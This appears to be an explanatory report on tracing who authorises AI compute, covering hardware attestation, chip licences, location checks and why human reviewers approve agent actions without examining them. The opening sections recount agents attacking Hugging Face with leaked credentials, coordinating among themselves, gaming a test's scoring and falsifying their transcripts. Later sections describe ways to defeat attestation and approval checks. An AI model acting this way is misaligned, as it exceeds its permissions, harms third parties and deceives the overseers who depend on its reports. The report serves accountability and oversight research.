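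Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system. The company could tell that it was dealing with agents before it publicly linked them to OpenAI. In compute records, by contrast, it is usually easy to name the customer but hard to establish whether an agent was involved. The agents also used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so a log of user names alone would have pointed to people who had no part in the intrusion.

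On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests involving the package service, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account. Neither company's user names had settled who was responsible, and the connection came from matching details in two separate sets of records.

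#### What the transcripts added

The fullest reconstruction relied on records that most clusters don't keep. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

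The agents chose their own names on the board. METR's investigators first thought that one name, PHASEONE, was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. To find out who had written what, they traced messages to actions in the transcripts. They checked a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so they covered only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

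The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. A scheduler's log would have shown more precisely when a run began, but not the agents' reasons.

Those reasons are the main evidence that no person ordered the attack. Each agent had instructions to solve its task in one specified way. In their reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help them and their peers cheat the test's automated scoring. Credentials and job records would have been the same if an employee had secretly told the agents to attack, so they could not have ruled that out.

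However, agents can tamper with transcripts. About 7 per cent of those METR evaluated were falsified in places, showing one command when the machine had run another. All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By contrast, OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

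Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR also gave much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR caught these agents making mistakes and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. It did not notice them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. Working out who did what in a very large run may therefore require trusting some agents to report on others.

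### Whose idea was the workload?

Better credentials would have made it easier to match OpenAI's agents to their messages, but they would have missed much of the direction on the board, because agents gave each other assignments in writing. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A chain of "act" fields records who received authority to act for whom, so it omits an agent that persuades another to do something without giving it a token.

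The same gap exists in ordinary, authorised research. Suppose Ines asks an agent to find a cheaper way of training a coding model and gives it a fixed budget for the month. The agent runs 300 experiments, and experiment 212 cuts the training cost by a fifth. Every log entry correctly names Ines as the subject and the agent as the actor. Ines may have suggested experiment 212 in her instructions, or the agent may have found it in a published paper or thought of it after experiment 211 failed. The log entry would be identical in all three cases, because it records whose authority the agent used and has no field for where the idea came from.

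Human laboratories have always had this difficulty. A director sets a goal, a junior researcher picks the experiments, and both may later remember having had the crucial idea. Colleagues who were at the meeting can usually help settle the matter. With an agent, the closest substitute for these witnesses is the instructions and the transcript, which an investigator can search for the first appearance of the idea. If it is in Ines's instructions, she at least passed it on, though she might have got it from a different model. If it first appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent probably introduced it, although a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its choice.

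Often a workload will have no single origin. Ines might write "try smaller batches", and the agent might choose the batch size, combine it with a change to the training data and decide to repeat the run four times. Ines gave the instruction, but the agent made most of the choices that determined how the chips were used.

Having an idea is also different from directing the work. If an agent proposes ten experiments and Ines rejects seven for good reasons, she has directed the use of compute even though none of the ideas was hers. If she mentioned an idea in March and an agent acts on it in October without telling her, she didn't make that decision. A "proposed by" field in the scheduler would therefore be useful mainly alongside a record of what Ines turned down.

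## What can attestation by the hardware prove about who authorised a job?

A log of user names is only as reliable as the people and programs that can edit it or use someone else's login. Attestation is harder to fake, because a chip signs a statement about its own state with a key that the software running on it can't read. Ordinary attestation identifies a device and its software. To identify the people who approved a job, engineers have to add those people's signatures.

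### How attestation works

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a distant H100 is genuine and runs unmodified firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the private key can produce one.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash.
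3. The operator's checking service, called the verifier, sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The chip combines the random number, the hashes and some of its settings in a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, looks for its own random number, and compares the hashes with the values that the chipmaker publishes for approved firmware.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. If every check succeeds, the operator knows that a device with this key responded just now and that it loaded this firmware when it last started. The operator still has to trust the chipmaker to keep the keys secret and publish honest reference values, the verifier to check the report correctly, and everyone with physical access not to have tampered with the chip.

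Hardware attestation is already in commercial use. Intel runs a verification service that supports Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs, individually or in groups. A GPU's report doesn't cover the training script. To cover it, the operator also needs a report from the server's main processor, which can measure the software environment in which the job starts.

Even together, the two reports would not show who started the 2 a.m. job logged under Ines's name. If the same code ran on the same machines, the hashes would be identical whether Ines, her pipeline or her AI agent submitted it.

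### Proving what a training run did

An attestation report describes a single moment, but a training run can last for months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to reconstruct a run afterwards.

At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze a chip and copy the part of the model's weights in that chip's memory to the developer's storage. It would also save a hash of that copy where the developer couldn't alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

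The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the settings, the training data and intermediate copies of the weights. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could demand the matching weights and the transcript of the training that produced them. Shavit thinks it plausible that a false transcript would be very hard to construct, because the settings and data almost completely determine the weights. Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much compute as the original, so the scheme uses a variant of proof-of-learning, an earlier method in which a verifier repeats selected stretches of training and compares the results.

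Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 1.27 × 10^26 operations, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly uses twice that many. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are evidence of a violation, because the run was within the limit until then. If the second half takes a year, it occupies about 4,000 chips at full speed, or 4 per cent of the fleet. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. One random inspection therefore has a probability q of about 3.8 per cent of finding evidence. The chance that at least one of n inspections finds evidence is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which reaches 90 per cent at about 60 inspections a year.

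Small runs are much harder to catch. For an experiment of 10^24 operations, the same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year. The scheme would therefore miss most of the work that AI agents are most likely to start on their own, unless inspectors visited a large part of the fleet.

Signed firmware and attestation exist, but Shavit presented the full scheme as "a high-level solution design" with open problems. One is that firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Another is how to check a transcript without seeing the developer's secrets.

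If every problem were solved, an inspector could establish how large a run was and what data it used, but could not tell from the weights who approved it. The same data and settings lead to nearly the same weights whoever gives permission.

### Hardware that can refuse a job

Shavit's inspectors would usually discover a violation after it happened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could enforce a rule during the run. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work. An added guarantee processor would check an AI chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the processor and the chip from tampering. The system's operators could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

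The guarantee processor must be placed where it can monitor the work and stop it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines an "interlock", which places the processor on the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip. One way to build this is to repurpose the network controller that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so a processor at that point could halt the run by blocking the traffic. The paper also considers adding parts to existing chips, or changing only their firmware or software.

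The 2025 reports describe technology that still needed funding and development. The H100 and B200 can attest to their state but have no guarantee processor.

A chip-level licence is a simpler control. It is a small file, signed by the issuer, that specifies which chip it is for, how many operations the chip may perform and when the permission expires. The chip's firmware checks the signature, counts the operations and stops working when the allowance runs out. Shavit describes a version that licenses programs instead of chips, in which a trusted server must examine and sign the training code before the firmware will execute it. Apple similarly prevents iPhones from running unsigned apps.

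Nvidia has tried a related restriction, using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs. In March 2021 it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one GPU model. A compulsory licence for the chips that train large AI models remains a proposal.

A licence is good evidence that whoever controlled the issuer's key permitted a certain amount of computation. If a server issues licences automatically to every paying customer, a licence is no better evidence of human judgement than a quota is.

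### Checking where a chip is

Governments have shown more interest in where a chip is than in what it runs, because smugglers move chips into China despite US export controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

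A location check is an attestation in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the chip's key and answering from a nearby computer.

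This method has worked on H100s in a demonstration, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the research centre CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

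Nvidia's own tool for this is Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small monitoring program on each GPU server. According to Nvidia, the program reports inventory and faults and supports attestation. The tool can also estimate location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use the tool if they are outside the United States, but gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than half the number in Colossus 1. A smuggler is unlikely to install the program, but a chip that stops reporting gives Nvidia a reason to visit the site. Nvidia plans to continue such visits.

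#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make such checks a legal duty. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose site inspections, declarations by companies or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that companies would also have to report a chip that turned up in the wrong place.

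Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" inspections should be random, because a company that expects a visit can move things before the inspectors arrive. Shavit's scheme uses random snapshots and inspections to avoid the same problem.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December, so the Act was close to passing but not yet law.

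Location checks would help an investigator confirm that the chips in a compute ledger exist and are where the developer claims. They don't reveal what the chips compute or on whose instructions.

### Objections to controls in hardware

Cost is the most common complaint. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia staff privately said of the technology, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its plan to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account. Delay may be a more realistic worry. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

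In Shavit's scheme, freezing one chip for a snapshot can hold up thousands of others in the same run, so Shavit would take snapshots only as often as inspections require. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the number of inspectors needed would grow with the world's computing capacity.

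Developers also worry about exposing their secrets. Shavit replies that the weights would stay in the developer's own storage and that inspectors would begin with hashes, which don't reveal the underlying files. Chips could be inspected at a neutral site after their storage is removed. Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processor check a rule locally, so that outsiders learn whether the developer complied without seeing the model. Both replies are reasonable in principle, but the hardest part, checking a confidential training run without exposing it, is the least developed.

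Security flaws are a stronger objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in chips and the systems that depend on them. Attestation also has flaws. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors that used equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys, including attestation keys that also let them defeat the protections on Nvidia GPUs. The attack requires physical access, which a developer always has to its own machines. Shavit had already conceded that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation, and therefore wanted inspectors to look for physical damage. Such inspections are a good defence against attacks that damage the chip but a weaker one against attacks like TEE.fail, which read signals outside the processor.

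The same features could also help governments control people. Whoever issues chip licences can withhold them from a political opponent or a foreign country. Shavit proposes covering only specialised data-centre chips, not personal computers, so that even an authoritarian government running the system could not use it to prevent small-scale training. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring them. A chipmaker could still install one voluntarily, and a later law could require it.

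### Tying two people to one job

None of these proposals records who approved a job, but engineers could record this by combining attestation with hardware security keys, small devices that hold a private key and sign only after someone touches them. Each signature would apply to one job, whereas the delegation tokens described earlier show whom an agent may act for.

Suppose Ines wants to fine-tune a coding model. Before the job can start, her software writes a specification that contains:

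- a hash of the code, including every software package it needs
- a hash of the model's starting weights
- a list of the data files, with a hash of each
- the settings, such as the learning rate
- the size, 64 GPUs for at most 48 hours, which is 3,072 chip-hours
- a unique job number, the name of the cluster and a deadline for starting

The software then computes one hash of the whole specification. Ines's manager reads the specification and touches a security key, which signs the hash. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for such keys, the signed data also indicate whether someone touched the key and whether they entered a PIN or passed a biometric check. A second approver, from another team, does the same with a different key.

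When the job reaches the cluster, a gatekeeper program recomputes every hash from the files that the machines are about to load. It releases the GPUs only after confirming that both signatures match those hashes, that they come from two registered people, and that nobody has used the job number before.

| Change after both people sign | Result | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one line of code | The hashes differ and the job doesn't start | Nothing more |
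| Someone replaces a data file | The hashes differ and the job doesn't start | A hash for each file, since a folder name would stay the same |
| An agent requests 640 GPUs | The sizes differ and the job doesn't start | Nothing more |
| The job is still running after 48 hours | The check at the start can't prevent this | A gatekeeper that stops the job at its limit |
| The code downloads new instructions while it runs | The hashes still match | No internet access, or a record of every download |
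| A machine fails and the job restarts | The hashes match and the job continues | A running total of the hours already used |

Attestation makes it harder for an administrator to bypass the gatekeeper. The company encrypts the starting weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate server, which releases it only to machines whose attestation reports show they are running the approved gatekeeper software. A job that bypasses the gatekeeper can't read the weights. However, a job that trains a new model from public data doesn't need those weights, so the machines themselves would have to block unapproved software.

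Every part of this design exists. Signing takes minutes per job, which is too long for every job on a large cluster, so a developer could require signatures only for jobs above a certain size. Smaller jobs would run under a signed project budget, whose approvers would not have seen the individual jobs it covered.

Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem. The model generates much of its training data during the run, so the approvers can sign the program that produces the data but not the data itself.

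### What a key press proves

A valid signature proves that someone or something used a particular key to sign a particular specification. If the key requires a touch, a person was probably present. The company can connect the signature to a named person only if it also handed that person the key face to face and knows that they didn't lend it out. If a job requires signatures from two people, one engineer who borrows a colleague's key can supply both.

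Registration is another weak point. With the kind of access that OpenAI's models used in July 2026 to create administrator accounts, an agent could generate a key in software and register it under a new approver's name. Many security keys come with an attestation certificate from their manufacturer, so the company can reject keys that exist only in software by requiring a certificate at registration. It could also require two existing approvers to sign for each new approver.

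Most security keys have no screen, so approvers depend on their computers to show what they are signing. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after altering the web page on which staff reviewed transfers. The staff saw a routine transfer and signed a different one with their hardware keys. An agent that controlled a manager's laptop could do the same with a job specification. A separate device that computes the hash itself and displays the main terms would help, but an approver can check "64 GPUs, 48 hours" on a small screen far more easily than 20,000 lines of code.

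If registration is careful and the screen is trustworthy, the signatures identify the person who approved the job, which is the fourth rung of the ladder, but they don't show that the approval was a considered decision. A manager might have touched the key while talking on the phone, or because a director had ordered that every job start by midnight.

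## Why do people approve what they have not examined?

A manager who approves a job while talking on the phone may be careless, or may be using limited time sensibly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic model of the second case and explains how one person can hold formal authority over a decision while another has the real authority.

### When signing unread pays

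In the model, a superior (the "principal") holds the right to decide, and a subordinate (the "agent", which in economics means anyone who acts for someone else) proposes projects. The possible projects look identical until somebody studies them, and at least one would do so much damage that nobody would want to choose blindly. The superior puts in some effort and has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same, with probability e.

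An informed superior picks her own favourite project. If she is uninformed, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, which is the project that suits him best. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that he is. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, 100 decisions divide as follows.

| Who is informed | Decisions | Result |
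|---|---|---|
| The superior, with or without the subordinate | 10 | The superior's choice goes ahead |
| Only the subordinate | 81 | The subordinate's choice goes ahead with the superior's signature |
| Neither | 9 | No project |

Ninety-one projects go ahead with a signature, and the subordinate chose 81 of them. An approval log would record all 91 in the same way.

To see why the superior accepts this, let B be her profit from her own favourite project and α the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The subordinate's private benefit from his favourite is b, and he can expect a fraction β of it from hers. Their payoffs are:

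- superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort
- subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of his effort

If B is 100 and α is 0.8, the superior can expect 10 from the projects she chooses herself and 64.8 from those she approves unread. If she refused everything she had not examined, she could expect only the 10.

She also has less reason to check when her subordinate shares her interests, and little reason if the subordinate is competent too. Each unit of E adds (1 − αe)B to her profit, so raising E by one percentage point adds 0.28 when α is 0.8 and about half as much when α is 0.95.

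Overload also lowers E, because in the model the burden of supervision depends on the superior's total effort across all her subordinates. A manager who can examine ten jobs a day can examine every job when there are ten, but only a tenth of them when there are a hundred. Aghion and Tirole find that an optimal firm always overloads its superiors somewhat, because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. That benefit may not carry over to AI agents, which don't obviously need this incentive to put in effort.

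Approving a project unread is worthwhile only if the subordinate's preferred project is rarely very bad for the superior. With the numbers above, a 1 per cent chance of losing 8,000 would cancel the expected profit of 80 from an unread project. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that the superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. This lets her use some of her authority without studying everything.

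### What reviewers miss

The superior in the model knows whether she is informed, but real reviewers can believe they are checking a machine when they mostly aren't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found the bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams, and found that training and instructions did not prevent it.

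In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine for faults. Participants noticed only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, but about four fifths when its reliability varied. Those who only had to monitor the engine performed well, so the missed faults came from having other work to do alongside a system that seemed dependable.

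Expertise can even make the problem worse. The Transmitter describes a test in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the assistance.

Doctors often override software warnings about drugs. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, the software displays an alert, which the doctor can override. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Nanji and colleagues found in 2014 that outpatient clinicians overrode about half of more than 150,000 alerts, and judged about half of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians also become less likely to accept reminders as the number of reminders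 grows, which researchers call alert fatigue. In a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, each additional reminder during a patient's visit cut the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder by about 30 per cent.

### Reading the plan without choosing it

A reviewer can also study a proposal carefully and still leave the choice to whoever proposed it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative.

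The work described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly pointed against it.

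The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The coin flips on the four decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations to expand or end the programme, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61 per cent. More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

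KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The main effect is too large for that to explain. A better objection is that these participants had nothing to lose by following the agent. Both options were defensible, the cooperative didn't exist, and nobody had spent years arguing for one method over the other. A research director with strong views on how to train a model would probably resist more. Still, many choices about experiments are similarly close, and the reasons a director writes down for a run may have come from an agent.

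People also follow advice that is bad for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a secret objective to promote an inferior option. In financial decisions, these advisers shifted participants' preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, and at least 79 per cent of participants still called them helpful. In the model's terms, the users could not tell that α was low.

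### How often do users say yes?

The most direct evidence about approving agents' actions comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

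A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, α is also the probability that superior and subordinate favour the same project. The superior examines a proposal with probability E, so she overrules it with probability E(1 − α). She refuses 2 per cent of proposals if she examines one in ten and disagrees with a fifth of those, but also if she examines all of them and disagrees with 2 per cent. Most commands a coding agent runs are routine, so a 3 per cent refusal rate could come from a user who examines every command or from one who examines few.

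Anthropic ran an experiment to separate the two possibilities. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

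The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check that it sells. The decline over a session may partly reflect that quick approvers get through more prompts and so account for more of the later approvals. Even so, real users would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to catch even half of them.

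People did much better in a browser game that had them approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 games and found that the average player caught two thirds of the threats, though 7 per cent of players approved everything. But about a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools missed more of them when they were rare. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer of compute requests is also looking for something rare, because nearly every request is legitimate.

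Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered any Python script, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

People who are careful in one task may be careless in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but few people have a reason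 to overstate how careless they are.

### Watching instead of approving

Earlier figures can be read more favourably. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight, and that they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

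Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts a project without permission, and the superior can stop it later at some cost. She intervenes only when the loss from letting it continue exceeds that cost. The arrangement suits compute fairly well, since a manager who cancels a 48-hour job after two hours saves most of the chip time. It is much less suited to a job that deletes data or sends a model's weights outside the company.

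The figures support this reading only in part. Interruptions and automatic approvals are averaged separately, so the people who switched off the prompts may not be the ones who interrupt. The reasons for interrupting also vary. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is clearly direction. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

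Someone also has to be present to watch an agent work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a person to follow, but the longest turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. Since then, Anthropic reports, the robotics company Nuro has run research agents overnight to try to improve evaluation scores. Engineers review the finished code in the morning, but nobody is watching when the agents choose their experiments.

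### What the organisation adds

Human psychology already makes careful review hard, and a signer's employer can make it harder, most simply through time pressure. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less when a project will soon lose its value, and that she signs without checking at all if the subordinate's interests are close enough to hers. The cost of delay is easy to calculate when reserved chips sit idle until a workload is approved. At two dollars per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $20,000 an hour, so a reviewer who takes a day to read the plan costs the company $480,000.

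Some requests contain too little information for a reviewer to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks harmless, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A request to run a training script on 64 GPUs has the same weakness, and a reviewer who opens the script may not understand it.

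A reviewer who has not examined a proposal tends to rely on the proposer's reputation. This is reasonable after a hundred good proposals, but it means the next one will pass easily whatever it contains. Refusing is also harder than agreeing, because the refuser has to give reasons, delay colleagues and perhaps defend the decision to a director, whereas someone who approves a mediocre experiment will probably never hear of it again. Some superiors hold back deliberately, to build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because such a superior knows what she is approving.

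The signer may also be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, despite having had little control, and this protects the technical system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system sent a valve the command to close, whether or not the valve closed. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and much of the blame fell on them.

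An organisation could easily arrange this on purpose, though Elish does not claim that they always do. A company that needs a name on every large training run could appoint an approver who has no time to read the plans and no real power to refuse them. The signatures would then be reliable evidence of whom the company would hold responsible, but almost no evidence of who chose the runs.

Governments have often written rules that risk this result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used in public decisions. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect.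 The policies then do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that bought it to the official who uses it. A law requiring a named officer to approve each large training run would be open to the same criticism unless it also ensured that the officer had the time and expertise to review the run and the power to refuse it.

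### Which causes grow as agents do more?

More proposals per reviewer lower E directly, and harder proposals take more effort to understand. Speed also adds pressure, because human review becomes the longest wait in the process when an agent can design its next experiment within seconds.

Better agents also weaken the incentive to check. If e rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and α from 0.8 to 0.95, the value of one more percentage point of E falls from 0.28 to about 0.06. A reviewer may rightly conclude that reading is no longer worth the trouble, and an agent with a hidden aim would then be hardest to catch. Whether the blame problem also grows depends on how companies and courts assign responsibility.

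Checking could take less effort if agents explained their proposals well, but the quality of an explanation depends on the agent's incentives. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from helping his superior investigate only if β, the share of his private benefit that he gets from the superior's favourite project, is greater than e. When e is 0.9, that share must exceed 90 per cent. AI agents may not have private benefits in the economist's sense, but an agent trained to get its proposals approved could have a comparable incentive to leave out awkward details.

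### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people to be careful is the easiest remedy, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests it is among the weakest. Holding them responsible works better under some conditions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants had the information they needed to check the aid, which someone in a moral crumple zone lacks.

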